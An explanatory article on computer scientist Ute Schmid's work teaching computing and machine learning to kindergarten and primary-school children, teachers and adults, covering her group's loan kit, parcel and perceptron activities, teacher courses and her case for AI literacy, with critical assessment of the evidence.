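# Ute Schmid on AI literacy and teaching AI to children and schools

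## A computing kit for kindergartens and primary schools, 2008 to 2018

Ute Schmid is a German computer scientist and professor of Cognitive Systems at the University of Bamberg. She researches machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers build a program's behaviour from example data instead of writing its rules by hand. She works particularly on explainable machine learning, which aims for results people can follow, and human-like machine learning, which draws on how people learn. She has taught computing to young children since about 2008, and machine learning to children, teachers and the public since about 2019. She leads the Forschungsgruppe Elementarinformatik (FELI), a Bamberg research group on computing for kindergartens and primary schools, and sits on the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt).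 Much of her public work concerns AI literacy, the knowledge and skills non-specialists need to use AI systems, judge their output and take part in decisions about them.

Each German state runs its own schools, so a university group cannot get new teaching material adopted nationwide through a single ministry. The states' education ministers coordinate their policies in a standing conference, the Kultusministerkonferenz (KMK). Schmid's group started with individual kindergartens and schools around Bamberg.

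### From workshops to a loan box

A kindergarten and later a primary school asked Schmid whether she could tell the children something about computer science. Schmid, Weitz and Gärtig-Daugs trace the project to these two requests in *Informatik in der Grundschule* (2018). They add that others who teach computing to young children report similar beginnings, above all Bell, Witten and Fellows, who wrote *Computer Science Unplugged* (1998). That book is a collection of activities that teach computing ideas with physical objects and games, without a computer.

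The Bamberg workshops began in 2008 and eventually covered every age from kindergarten to the last years of secondary school. In March 2015 Schmid and researchers from education, psychology and media education founded FELI to turn this experience into teaching material and test it. The group approached the task from computer science rather than from research on computer science education. Schmid and colleagues concede that, at least at first, they took no notice of relevant education research.

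Schmid's group had two complaints about how children usually meet computers. The first was that adults show them where to click. Werner, Gärtig-Daugs and Schmid argued in *Von Algorithmen und Pixeln*, published in the university's magazine in 2020, that this knowledge soon goes out of date because software changes fast, while a child who understands how something works can apply that understanding to the next device. The second complaint was about purely unplugged lessons. In *Zehn Jahre Elementarinformatik*, Schmid and Gärtig-Daugs (2017) hold that children who learn computing concepts away from the computer will not connect the two by themselves, so the lesson has to make the connection for them. They present this as the starting point of their approach, not as something they had tested. It explains why the group's material, though mostly wood, paper and plastic, keeps returning to a screen.

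The main product is the experimenter's kit (*Experimentierkiste Informatik*), a box that kindergartens and schools can borrow. FELI gives the age range as five to ten and lists six topics:

- the job of a computer scientist
- pixels, or how a computer draws pictures
- the difference between analog and digital
- the parts of a computer and what they are for
- algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for solving a problem
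- sorting and searching

The first of these matters more than it seems to. *Erfahrungsbericht* (Heller, 2017), an account of using the kit at a primary school, describes children who could all explain their parents' jobs but knew only that computer scientists do something with computers.

### How the kit teaches

The objects follow the approach of Maria Montessori, the Italian educator who gave children things to handle and try out for themselves. Schmid and colleagues play on the German word *begreifen*, which means "to understand" and contains the word for gripping. They rely on objects because children under ten are, in the terms of the psychologist Jean Piaget, still well short of the stage of formal thought, so a definition followed by an exercise will not teach them much.

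However, children do not learn a concept from objects alone. A child who builds a house from bricks may learn about houses or bricks rather than the concept the activity is meant to teach. The group draws on research into analogy, the process by which people notice that two different things share a structure. Older pupils can often pick up an idea from a single example, but Schmid and colleagues argue that younger children need to meet it in several forms and find what these have in common before they can separate it from any one of them. Each topic in the kit therefore includes several activities that look different but rest on the same principle, which the teacher is supposed to name aloud.

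Pupils can return to the same idea years later. A third-grader might learn selection sort by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item and putting it next in line. In secondary school, the class can analyse that procedure properly and compare it with a faster one such as quicksort.

Schmid and colleagues describe many primary teachers as having no background in computing and often being afraid of technology. They criticise school policy that consists of buying hardware and leaving teachers to work out what to do with it. The kit therefore includes a long manual that gives each unit's learning goals, link to the curriculum, time and materials, and explains technical operations step by step. The manual also places each unit in an existing school subject, because the group did not want computing to become a separate subject in primary school. Anke Steinhäuser added an online course for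 educators and teachers as part of a master's thesis.

### The pixel lesson

The kit's first topic is pixels, which the group considers suitable for kindergarten. The lesson starts with pictures that children have drawn with coloured pencils and pictures they have painted on a computer. The class works out how the two kinds differ and what they share, which leads to the question of how a computer represents a picture.

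The first answer uses Lego. The teacher shows the same picture, for example a house, twice on a Lego plate, once in large bricks and once in small ones. Each brick stands for one pixel. Comparing the two houses shows that smaller pixels allow a more detailed picture.

The teacher then shows the class a digital photograph on a real screen at several resolutions, perhaps one the children took themselves. Schmid and colleagues say this works best as a guessing game, in which the photograph appears first as a few coarse blocks and then in finer steps until somebody recognises it. The children discover that pictures which normally look smooth also consist of little squares.

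The children then make such pictures themselves. On one worksheet, which works like painting by numbers, they colour in every square marked 0 and leave every square marked 1 blank. The result is a binary image, a picture that can be described completely with two symbols. In another activity, they make a binary image by laying painted and unpainted wooden cubes in a frame, on top of a sheet of 0s and 1s that shows which cube goes where. The cubes come in two sizes, and the small ones give a finer picture but take much longer to lay. If the edge of each cube is half as long, the same frame holds four times as many, though the lesson does not require this arithmetic. Children who want to go further can design a picture by writing their own 0s and 1s in an empty grid.

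In an additional lesson, the children paint a picture in Tux Paint, a children's drawing program, and view it at different resolutions, as they did with the photograph.

The manual warns teachers that the lesson could lead children to think that pixels are building bricks or that pixels can only be black or white. Both misunderstandings follow naturally from the materials. The varied examples should help prevent the first, since a photograph contains no bricks, but only testing what children learn from the lesson could show whether the examples help.

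### Trials in kindergartens and schools

Preschool children in two kindergartens were the first to try the kit. According to Universität Bamberg's final report on the project, *Abschlussbericht zur „Mobilen Informatiklernwerkstatt für Vor- und Grundschule“*, the sessions took place on eight mornings in March and early April 2016, for an hour each, first in Hallstadt and then in Bamberg.

Members of the project team attended the trials and watched how the children and their educators worked with the material. FELI's slides on the kit and its evaluation, *Experimentierkiste Informatik*, list what the group asked educators and teachers to rate, mostly on a five-point scale. The items include the clarity of the manual, the preparation time, their own enjoyment, whether they meant to use the material again, and how well the tasks suited the children's dexterity and understanding.

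FELI wanted quick feedback from these trials so that it could revise the kit's material and manual as it went along. The final report draws on them and on others in three primary-school classes and two classes at special-needs schools. It concludes that the material suits children and that educators and teachers are highly motivated to use it.

Trials of this kind are good at finding tasks that do not work, but they are much weaker evidence that children learn from the kit. The observers belonged to the team that made the material, and an educator's wish to use it again does not measure what the children understood.

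According to its slides, FELI also checked what the children knew by asking them to judge statements before and after a unit, for instance that larger pixels make a picture easier to recognise. Preschool children answered with a green smiling card for yes or a red sad one for no. They also showed how interesting they found computer science by choosing where to stand along a line. Under "selected results", however, the slides quote three teachers and give no test scores. One of the teachers, from a special-needs school, reports large learning gains. That teacher was better placed to judge whether the class was engaged than to separate what the children had learned from what they already knew.

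Schools began using the kit in summer 2016. Two third-grade classes in Gaustadt used it for project days that July. In October, a primary school in Coburg-Neuses used it on seven mornings, with 45 minutes for each class from second to fourth grade, and in May 2017 a first grade in Lichteneiche had a project week with it. The longest recorded use was from September to December 2017 at the primary school in Burgebrach, where all four grades combined the kit with the Calliope mini, a small programmable circuit board for schools. By 2018, according to Schmid and colleagues, schools and kindergartens had booked out the kit several months ahead. This demand suggests that teachers find the kit usable, which was half of the group's aim.

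*Kindliche Modelle der digitalen Welt* (Gärtig-Daugs, Weitz and Schmid, 2017), a two-page paper, dealt with children's models of the digital world. *Mental Models, Career Aspirations, and the Acquirement of Basic Concepts* (Wolking and Schmid, 2017), also two pages long, evaluated the kit, looking at children's mental models (their own ideas of how a computer works), the jobs they hoped for and the concepts they picked up. In their 2020 article, Werner and colleagues described a pilot study that looked at children at a single point in time. Many of the children could reflect critically on their own use of media and describe some first computing concepts. A study of this kind cannot show that the kit produced those abilities, and Werner and colleagues wrote that the effect of using the material continuously in lessons still needed study.

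Training teachers proved harder than lending out the box. The group had planned a course for June 2016 with the Akademie für Lehrerfortbildung in Dillingen, a teacher-training academy, for people who would then pass the content on to colleagues. Too few signed up, and the organisers cancelled it. Other sessions took place, including one for teachers in Hamburg in September 2017 and one in Bamberg that October, so the cancellation does not show a general lack of interest. Still, it is a concern for a method that relies on teachers who are new to the subject.

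### Should children start without a computer?

A more demanding test of the kit's general approach than its own trials would compare the programming skills of children who begin with unplugged lessons and children who begin at a screen. If unplugged lessons build understanding, the first group should do better.

In *To Scratch or not to Scratch?!*, Hermans and Aivaloglou (2017) compared computer-based and unplugged programming lessons with 35 primary-school children in Delft, in the Netherlands. Half the children started with four lessons on the computer, and the other half with four unplugged lessons, which use no computer. Both groups then spent four weeks on Scratch, a programming language in which children snap together blocks on the screen. After the eight weeks, the two groups had mastered programming concepts equally well. The children who had started unplugged were more confident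 that they could understand the concepts, and they used a wider selection of Scratch blocks in their own programs.

This result is mildly encouraging for the unplugged approach, which is useful to schools with few computers. The children who spent four weeks away from the computer understood the material neither better nor worse than the other group. However, with about 17 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

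Schmid's own group took up the question eight years later in *Teaching Programming in Primary School* (Münsterberg, Schmid, Grabisch and colleagues, 2025). They suspected that children who simply start programming may finish their tasks without grasping the ideas behind them. They wrote unplugged material on conditionals, which make a program act only if something is true ("if the soil is dry, water the plant"), and loops, which make it repeat a step. The children also wrote programs in a simple language made of command cards. In the computer-based part, they programmed the Calliope with Scratch, starting with simple tasks and going on to a light-sensitive device and a moisture controller for plant pots.

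Two fourth-grade classes at one school did both parts, two days for each, in opposite orders. After each part the children looked at pieces of code and had to recognise where a loop or a conditional would improve them. The numbers of children who answered correctly were:

| | Loops, after first part | Loops, after both parts | Conditionals, after first part | Conditionals, after both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
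| Unplugged first (18 children) | 15 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Computer first (19 children) | 4 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The most striking gap is in the first column, 15 of 18 against 4 of 19. At that point, one class had done only the unplugged part and the other only the computer part, so the figures compare two kinds of teaching, not their order. The unplugged material was written to introduce loops and conditionals systematically, while the computer part, as *Teaching Programming in Primary School* describes it, consisted of programming tasks. The class that began with cards may have done better because someone had explained loops to the children, and a clear explanation at the computer might have worked just as well.

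The effect of order can be judged only after both parts, when all the children had received the same lessons. The unplugged-first class was still ahead, by 16 of 18 to 12 of 19 on loops and by 12 to 9 on conditionals. These differences are small. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for counts of this size, gives a probability of about 12 percent that a gap at least as large as the one on loops would arise by chance. Even this overstates the evidence for an effect, because the test treats the children as independent, but each order was tried with only one class, which had its own history. One class may also have been ahead from the start, since the opening questionnaire asked about interest and experience in mathematics and computing and did not test the concepts themselves. Münsterberg and colleagues present the figures descriptively and do not claim statistical significance.

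The results of the two experiments are more alike than they first appear. Starting unplugged did no harm in either, and the clearest advantage, on loops in Bamberg, came from the comparison that did not involve the order of lessons. Both experiments dealt with programming and schoolchildren, so they add nothing to what the 2016 kindergarten trials showed about the kit's most ambitious use, teaching five-year-olds about pixels.

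Both Bamberg classes found the computer part more fun than the unplugged part, rating them 4.57 and 3.51 on average, and their opinions of the unplugged part varied more. Two teachers who had watched the workshops would still start with unplugged activities, but they found the cards more demanding and saw how much the computers fascinated the class. They proposed alternating between the two, much as the pixel lesson goes from Lego to a photograph on the screen and back to wooden cubes.

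## Teaching children how machines learn, from 2019

A child who sorts cards with selection sort follows written steps, and the cards always end up in order if the child makes no mistakes. Nobody can write down a complete list of steps for recognising a cat in a photograph, so developers have a program learn from example photographs instead. Schmid (2024), in *Lernen über und mit KI*, slides from a workshop on AI and education, recommends machine learning for problems that people cannot fully describe. She adds that anyone who uses AI methods gives up the guarantee of a correct and complete answer. The experimenter's kit does not cover programs that learn from examples, so Schmid and her colleagues wrote new material about them.

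### Presents in parcels

The new material began with a book for readers aged 12 and up, *Künstliche Intelligenz selber programmieren für Dummies Junior* ("Programming artificial intelligence yourself"), which Wiley-VCH published in 2019. Readers first learn enough Python to write loops and functions. They then write small programs that draw conclusions from a network of facts, learn from examples, play tic-tac-toe and process language. The chapter on learning has 37 pages, about twice as many as any other.

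Much of that chapter is about working out which parcels contain a present. Readers program a perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, to do this, then test it and go on to harder parcel problems. They also program a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. A later part deals with learning and prejudice.

Schmid, Weitz and Siebers (2025) revised and extended the whole book for a second edition, which was on sale in 2024 despite its 2025 date. ChatGPT had appeared since the first edition, and they added the question of how computers generate text and images.

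Python is too hard for most primary-school children. *Grundkonzepte des Maschinellen Lernens für die Grundschule* (Schmid, Gärtig-Daugs and colleagues, 2021) covers machine learning for these younger children, including biases and generalisation errors, the mistakes a system makes when it applies what it has learned to new cases. It uses the parcels again, in a game for two played without a computer.

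Gärtig-Daugs and Schmid (2025), in *Fostering data and AI competencies in primary schools*, describe how it works. One child, the guesser, closes their eyes. The other hides coins in a set of parcels by following a printed template, for example one with a coin in every parcel wrapped in dotted paper. The hider then pushes forward the few parcels marked with an arrow on the template. The guesser may look inside only these parcels, compares those with a coin to those without, and has to say which of the other parcels hold one. In the dotted-paper example, the guesser also has to work out that the size of the parcels is irrelevant.

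The opened parcels are the training examples, and the unopened ones are new cases where the guesser applies the rule. What the guesser can learn depends heavily on where the arrows are. Suppose the guesser may open only a large dotted parcel with a coin and a small plain one without. "Dotted" and "large" then explain the coins equally well, and the guesser cannot know which is right without opening another parcel, such as a small dotted one.

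The toy maker HABA sells a similar game for children from the age of five in its *Digital Starter* series. The player is a robot dog called WiFi, looking for parcels with a bone inside. The series also has games on algorithms, pixels and neural networks. Gärtig-Daugs names FELI as the developer of the series in *Lehren und Lernen mit und über digitale Medien im Elementar-LLab*.

The parcel game gives children a fair idea of what learning from examples means, but they solve it as people do, by noticing a pattern. It does not show them how a program with no prior knowledge of parcels could learn the same rule.

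### Weights and sums

A perceptron finds the rule by arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. It learns by changing the weights. A neural network connects many of these artificial neurons.

The neural-network game in the *Digital Starter* series lets children work through this arithmetic with physical objects. HABA supplies a wooden laptop, two ready-made networks and cards with numbers printed on them. During training, the children give the numbers on the training cards different weights in the network and read the result off a slider. They then use test cards to check whether the laptop can detect, from the numbers alone, if the animal they are looking for is hidden underneath. Because the animal stays hidden, the children can see that the network works only with numbers.

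A small example, invented here and not taken from Schmid's material, shows how a perceptron corrects its weights. Presents are in all parcels with a ribbon, whatever the paper. The perceptron has two inputs, ribbon and red paper, and each is 1 if the parcel has that feature and 0 if it does not. A parcel with a ribbon but no red paper is therefore (1, 0). The threshold is 0.5. The weights start at 0 for the ribbon and 1 for red paper, so the perceptron begins with the wrong rule, "red paper means a present". After each error, the following amount is added to each weight, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0:

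(correct answer − given answer) × input

| Parcel (ribbon, red paper) | Weights before | Sum | Answer given | Correct answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | no | yes | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | yes | no | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes | (1, 0) |

For the parcel in the top row, the correct answer minus the given answer is 1 − 0 = 1. The weight for ribbon rises by 1 × 1, and the weight for red paper stays the same because that input is 0. In the next row the difference is 0 − 1 = −1, so the weight for red paper falls to 0. The perceptron now classifies all three parcels correctly, and it would also correctly classify a parcel with neither feature.

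A single perceptron cannot learn some rules. If presents were in parcels with a ribbon or red paper but not both, each weight would have to be above 0.5 while their sum was at most 0.5, which is impossible. Networks with several layers of neurons can learn such rules.

Older children can also experiment with a perceptron inside a robot. *Perzeptrons programmieren und explorieren im Rahmen der Open Roberta Lernumgebung* (Münsterberg, Budde and colleagues, 2023), which Schmid co-wrote, describes how perceptrons were added to Open Roberta, a platform from the research organisation Fraunhofer on which children program robots by dragging blocks together. The children choose the inputs and outputs, set the weights and build an environment in which to train the perceptron. The robot's sensors supply the inputs, and the output controls what the robot does. The screen shows the calculation, so a child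 can change a weight and watch the robot behave differently. Münsterberg and colleagues had shown the robot to teachers and extended the work to networks with several layers, but had not yet evaluated how well children learn from it.

Another perceptron activity comes from outside Schmid's group, though the University of Bamberg published it. Müller-Unterweger, Löffler and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg describe it in *Das Wollperzeptron* and credit the original idea to Urs Lautebach. Pupils in groups of eight or nine play the "eyes" and "brains" of a perceptron that has to recognise a sport. Each eye checks a picture for one feature and holds up a sign for yes or no. The brains work out the answer from clothes pegs on strands of wool, which represent the weights, and after an error the group adds or removes pegs. None of the perceptrons can recognise a picture of a chess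 game, because nobody has trained them on it. Two members of that team and a colleague have since adapted the activity for a third- and fourth-grade lesson on sorting rubbish, described in the University of Bamberg's *Tagungsband der 2. Tagung KI und Bildung* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on AI and education.

### When the examples mislead

The invented perceptron can also show sampling bias, which occurs when training examples do not represent the cases the system will later have to classify. Suppose it starts again with the weights (0, 1), but its only training examples are a parcel with both features, which contains a present, and a parcel with neither, which does not. The sums are 1 and 0, so both answers are right. The weights change only after an error, so repeating the training leaves them at (0, 1).

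The perceptron has made no mistakes so far, but its rule is wrong. It will incorrectly predict a present in a parcel with red paper and no ribbon, and no present in a parcel with a ribbon and no red paper. The training answers were all correct, but every parcel with a ribbon also had red paper, so the examples could not show which of the two mattered. Adding one parcel with red paper, no ribbon and no present is enough to fix this. Going through the three parcels repeatedly changes the weights for ribbon and red paper from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0).

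Schmid illustrates sampling bias with two well-known cases: gender bias in a 2015 Amazon tool that rated applicants for software jobs, and ethnic bias in Google Photos. She also cites a 2019 paper by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues on "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to people's body language. Such a predictor gives right answers for the wrong reason, like the perceptron that relied on red paper.

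In her slides, Schmid warns against confusing sampling bias with inductive bias, the assumptions any learner needs to generalise from examples rather than only memorise them. Children rely on such assumptions too, and sometimes apply a rule too widely, as when a German child says *gegangt* instead of *gegangen*, or an English-speaking child says "goed". She describes stereotypes, such as the belief that girls cannot do maths, as the dark side of this ability to generalise. This may help children see that a program can be biased even if its programmer meant no harm.

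### A course for teachers

Few primary teachers have learned any of this. Gärtig-Daugs and Schmid point out that teacher training in Germany does not have to include data or AI. About a third of children aged six to 13 use voice assistants, according to a survey they cite.

Schmid, Gärtig-Daugs and Renata Szczepaniak lead an online course for these teachers, AI Campus' *Data literacy for primary schools*. It is free, takes about five hours and requires no previous knowledge. Each of its five modules gives teachers the background to a topic and ends with activities for the classroom:

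- **Data, information and knowledge:** children fill in fact sheets about themselves after looking at one for a fantasy character.
- **Storing data:** they represent pictures as 0s and 1s.
- **Learning from data:** teachers learn how a perceptron and a chatbot work, and children play the parcel game.
- **Reliability of data:** children write down room temperatures and see that measurements vary. They can also falsify a reading by breathing on the thermometer or pointing a hair dryer at it.
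- **Privacy and security:** they find out why longer passwords with more kinds of characters are safer.

The thermometer activity is easy to do, but it covers only one kind of bad data, the false readings from a manipulated thermometer. Sampling bias can arise even when every reading is true, so a teacher explaining the Amazon case would do better to go back to the parcels and leave out some of the examples.

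The course opened in March 2022, and 340 people had enrolled by September 2024. All of them answered a questionnaire at the start, but only 89 answered the one at the end. On a scale from 1 (very extensive) to 5 (very limited), these 89 rated their knowledge of the topics at 3.09 on average before the course and 1.9 after it. Of the 68 who answered a question about whether they could explain the topics to others, 52 said they could do so completely or to a large extent. Gärtig-Daugs, Werner and Troles (2022), in *Data literacy in primary school teachers' education and training*, had already reported from preliminary results that most participants felt able to pass on what they had learned.

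These answers show that people who finish the course feel more confident, but they are weak evidence of what teachers know or can teach. Three quarters of those enrolled did not answer the final questionnaire, and they may well have got less out of the course. Only 62 percent of the 89 were teachers or training to become teachers, and the youngest participant was nine. Nobody tested participants' knowledge, and Gärtig-Daugs and Schmid call for an objective test before and after the course. They report no results for children who played the parcel game.

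Schmid's group also surveyed student teachers in a Bamberg course on AI literacy in summer 2025. The students tried the Arithmetic Zoo, a set of tutoring programs that identify typical mistakes in children's arithmetic and respond with similar worked examples. According to the University of Bamberg proceedings, the students' average rating of the usefulness of such programs on an 11-point scale rose from 7.00 before the session to 8.13 after it and 8.19 about two weeks later. Their rating of ChatGPT in class rose from 7.07 to 7.69, then fell to 6.63. Neither change was statistically significant, and the ratings measure the students' opinions of the tools, not their understanding of how the tools work.

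### From image search to ChatGPT

Pupils who understand a simple example may not recognise the same idea in a real AI system. Franz Jetzinger and Tilman Michaeli of the Technical University of Munich studied this problem with ten teachers who were introducing AI in eleventh-grade computer science, and tested 192 pupils. They report in the University of Bamberg proceedings that pupils struggled to apply what they had learned to real systems and to analyse how training data affects a result. These pupils were several years older than the children who play the parcel game, so a seven-year-old would probably need help to connect the coins in the parcels with ChatGPT.

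Schmid's October 2024 slides include a lesson that introduces children to real systems in small steps. It starts with printed photographs. One child makes a request, such as "kitten on a red sofa", "polar bear with fish" or "dog with ball", and another looks for the matching photograph among similar ones, such as a kitten in a washbasin. Schmid expects the children to do this without mistakes.

The class then makes the same kind of request to Google's image search, which uses a neural network and returns some pictures that do not fit. These do no harm, because everyone knows what a kitten on a red sofa looks like and can ignore them.

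Next, the children search for trees: Norway maple, horse chestnut and hornbeam. Most of them will not know what a hornbeam looks like, so they cannot tell which pictures are right. The teacher asks how they could find out, and the class comes up with ideas such as asking an expert, checking Wikipedia or going to the library.

In the last part, the children ask ChatGPT to explain something they already know and check the answer. Then they ask about something they do not know and have to work out how to check that answer. They have already had this difficulty with the trees, so they know that output is hard to check when they do not know the answer themselves.

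The order is well chosen because the hornbeam gives children a concrete case in which they don't know enough themselves. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to repeat but hard to apply. The lesson also connects AI to ordinary school subjects, since a child who has learned to identify trees can judge the pictures.

The early steps may become harder to teach as the systems improve. Schmid notes on her slides that ChatGPT now correctly answers most of the questions it got wrong in late 2022 and early 2023. A class might therefore see no errors in the familiar part of the lesson and conclude that it can trust the answers in the unfamiliar part too. A teacher could prepare by saving a few wrong answers. The tree problem would remain even with a very accurate system, because the children still could not spot the occasional error.

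Schmid also compares the places where children might look things up. A search engine leads to websites, and a reader can judge whether a site belongs to a university hospital, a drug company or a shop for healing stones. On Wikipedia, people check the articles. ChatGPT on its own does not lead back to a source, although she adds that combining it with other methods can change this. When a chatbot gives links, children can start checking there, but they still need to judge the linked pages.

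The slides set out what children should realise at each step but include no classroom results. A fairly simple test would be to give children a mixture of right and wrong answers on unfamiliar topics some weeks after the lesson, and see whether those who took it check more of the answers, and check them better, than those who did not.

### Modules for six- to twelve-year-olds

Since then, Eva-Maria Weiss and Schmid have been combining these topics into a longer extracurricular programme for children aged six to twelve. According to their contribution to the University of Bamberg proceedings, the children first learn how computers take in, process, output and represent data, and what an algorithm is. They then learn about decision trees, perceptrons and neural networks. For generative AI, they mainly use the systems and discuss the output.

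The most ambitious module covers convolutional networks, neural networks that developers often use to recognise pictures. Convolution moves a small grid of weights across the pixels and produces a high value wherever the pixels match a certain pattern, such as an edge. Pooling then shrinks the result by combining neighbouring values, for instance by keeping only the largest. Both steps need a picture made of numbers, so the pixel lesson is good preparation. Schmid and FELI taught the topics in this order at a workshop day advertised by the University of Würzburg (2025), with pixel pictures in the morning and image recognition and generation in the afternoon.

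Weiss and Schmid want to simplify the ideas without making them inaccurate and to keep children from forming misconceptions. They describe the modules' design but do not yet report how children have done with them.

*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Grundschule* (Weitz and Schmid, 2026), a chapter in a book on computing education, covers what AI is, how primary school pupils develop AI skills, and which concepts and applications suit their age group. It also discusses the difficulties of fitting AI into the school curriculum.

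## Why she says citizens must understand machine learning

Schmid wants the children who play the parcel game to know how a machine-learning system learns, even though most of them will never build one. Her reason is that as adults they will live with such systems and have a say in how society uses them.

She makes this argument most fully in bidt's *Digital Literacy for All!*. The interview has no date, but it mentions her online course for primary teachers, so it is probably from 2022 or later. In outline, the argument runs:

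1. Digital technology is changing every part of society, including work, nursing and education.
2. A democracy therefore needs a broad debate about how people want to live, learn and work with AI.
3. Many people have false ideas about AI, which they get from science-fiction films or simplified media reports. Some fear that machines will take over the world, while others expect profits from every use of deep learning, the training of large neural networks.
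4. So everyone, "from skilled workers to hairdressers to journalists", needs some understanding of the mechanisms behind AI.

Nursing is a good example of a subject for debate. In another interview, bidt's *I would never walk across a bridge that an AI system built*, Schmid says people should consider which areas they want to keep for themselves, even where AI could take over. She would keep the relationships between nurse and patient and between teacher and learner human, but she is happy for AI to help nurses with their records and for robots to do some of the heavy work.

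Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth, because experts could correct people's false ideas about AI by telling them what the systems can and cannot do. Schmid needs a further reason why people should know how the systems work.

### What she wants people to know

Schmid takes her definition of AI literacy from a 2021 review by Ng and colleagues. Her conference slides, *AI Literacy* (Schmid, 2025), list three parts: understanding the core concepts and methods of AI, evaluating whether a technology suits a particular application, and reflecting on AI's effects on society and the environment. *Natürliche und künstliche Intelligenz* (Kerres and von Querfurth, 2026) lists four aspects from the same review, one of which is using and applying AI. Schmid does not list use separately, which fits her view in *Bildungskanon* (Schmid, 2024) that children who handle phones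 and tablets easily mostly know how to operate them, and that adults should not mistake this skill for knowledge of computing.

One of the three facts about AI she returns to most often is that learned models cannot be free of errors but are still useful. In *Bildungskanon* she explains that text generators produce sequences of words without drawing on knowledge of a subject. She therefore recommends them for rewording a text, finding ideas or structuring material, and tells users to check the content against other sources.

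Schmid points out that AI can help doctors examine more patients for skin cancer in less time, but that a model is only as good as its data set. Many people trust a system's output without question, especially if it is a number. A pupil's attention is much harder to measure than a length, but a program that scores attention produces a figure that looks just as exact.

Finally, people wrongly attribute human qualities to AI. They assume that a system good at one task can do others of similar difficulty, or that it understands what they type. Schmid partly blames the field's vocabulary, such as "intelligence", "perception" and "learning". She also objects to calling systems "self-learning", because companies employ large numbers of people to label data and generative AI needs extensive training in dialogue.

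### Lectures, articles and demonstrations for adults

Schmid gives talks at adult education centres and theatres and tries to describe AI as concretely as possible. She says many listeners become less afraid of the subject and better understand its opportunities and risks. In a talk on trust for vhs.wissen live, a nationwide online lecture series run by the adult education centres, she warned against both overestimating AI and distrusting it completely, according to bidt's *Ute Schmid at vhs.wissen live*. She wants people to calibrate their trust, relying on a system only as far as its performance on the task justifies.

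Such lectures probably miss many of the people Schmid has in mind. klaro!KI, a project at the universities of Bamberg and Würzburg, is for adults without academic training whose jobs have little or nothing to do with computing or AI. Felix Haase, Schmid and three colleagues describe it in the University of Bamberg proceedings *KIBIS 2025* (Schmid, Münsterberg and Weiss, 2026). They assume this group uses museums and adult education centres less than graduates do, and think it may be particularly vulnerable to disinformation. They also cite a 2019 study in which 58 percent of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media.

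In 2025 the team published six short illustrated articles on the project's website and in a chamber of commerce magazine. The articles explain what AI is, how computers learn, why ChatGPT does not really think, why AI makes mistakes, whether people can trust it and how society might develop with it. Readers could fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes and AI literacy before starting and answer four quiz questions after each article.

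Thirty people began the questionnaire and 16 passed its attention check. Only two participants belonged to the target group. Five people completed the quiz on the first article, three completed each of the next two, two completed the fourth, and nobody completed the last two.

These numbers are far too small to show whether the articles work. They do show how hard it is to reach the intended readers, and a business magazine may have been the wrong place to look for them.

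The project also took virtual- and augmented-reality demonstrations to a university exhibition and a city festival in Würzburg. Visitors could try a virtual therapist for fear of heights, a system that checks a user's identity and a program that transcribes medical consultations. Nine people took part in the evaluation. The first results suggest strong interest but a lot of uncertainty about what happens to the data and whether to trust the systems. The team is preparing a larger survey in which participants will read the articles and take the quizzes in one sitting.

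### Does knowing how AI learns improve judgement?

On her 2025 slides, Schmid responds to the common objection that nobody needs to understand how a car works to drive one. She replies that people know much more about cars than they think, for example that a car cannot fly and that driving into a wall is dangerous. She refers there to her handbook chapter, *Grundkompetenzen im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Literacy)* (Schmid, 2024).

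This is a good reply, but it supports less than she wants. Drivers know that cars cannot fly because they have seen many cars, though few drivers could explain how an engine works. People might likewise learn the limits of AI from experience, without hearing about weights and thresholds.

However, people learn less from experience with AI than with cars. A car that cannot do something fails visibly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, as children discover in Schmid's lesson on image search and ChatGPT. Researchers in Tübingen and at the Leibniz Institute for Science and Mathematics Education found that pupils who believe generative AI is all-knowing rarely correct this belief by themselves, and that those who do are mainly teenagers with very good results in cognitive tests (Universität Tübingen, 2026). The researchers warn that this could widen inequalities in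 education. Their finding is a reason to teach all pupils about AI's limits, but it does not show whether the lessons need to cover machine learning.

An example from Schmid's slides shows the difference between knowing the languages and knowing how machine learning works. In the sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty", "she" has to be the developer. The translation program DeepL turned the developer into a man, *den Entwickler*, so in the German sentence it is the cleaner who leaves the room dirty. A reader has to know both languages to notice the mistake. Knowing that such programs learn from existing texts, in which developers are probably mostly men, would not reveal it, but would give the reader a reason to check sentences about women in certain jobs especially carefully.

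In her vhs.wissen live lecture, Schmid said that judging the quality of an AI system's output is virtually impossible without both expertise in the subject and a basic understanding of AI. On her slides she adds that people also need to know why the system produced a particular output, and to stay mentally involved in the task.

The research she quotes there is better evidence that expertise matters than that AI literacy does. It analyzes experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis suggests that people who are better than the algorithm at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on it. It doesn't address whether they would have decided better still if they had known how the algorithm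 learns.

Felix Grelka, Marc Berges and Jonas Vollhardt of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg surveyed school managers across Germany in 2024 and 2025, and give preliminary results in Schmid and colleagues' proceedings. The managers often used AI at work, almost always generative AI. They reported engaging well with its limits and risks, but their technical understanding was rather low. If these answers are accurate, people can think critically about AI without knowing much about how it works, which would count against Schmid's argument. But people with little technical knowledge may also miss risks without realizing it, and so rate themselves too highly.

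Technical knowledge also does not automatically carry over to real systems, as Jetzinger and Michaeli found with their eleventh-graders. To test Schmid's claim more directly, researchers could teach one group how models learn and another only what mistakes models typically make, then compare how well the two groups judge new outputs.

Her case is stronger for some policy decisions. Suppose a school wants to buy software that scores pupils' attention. A parent who knows that such software learns from examples can ask useful questions without using any mathematics, such as who decided which pupils in the examples were attentive, and whether the pupils in the examples resembled those at this school.

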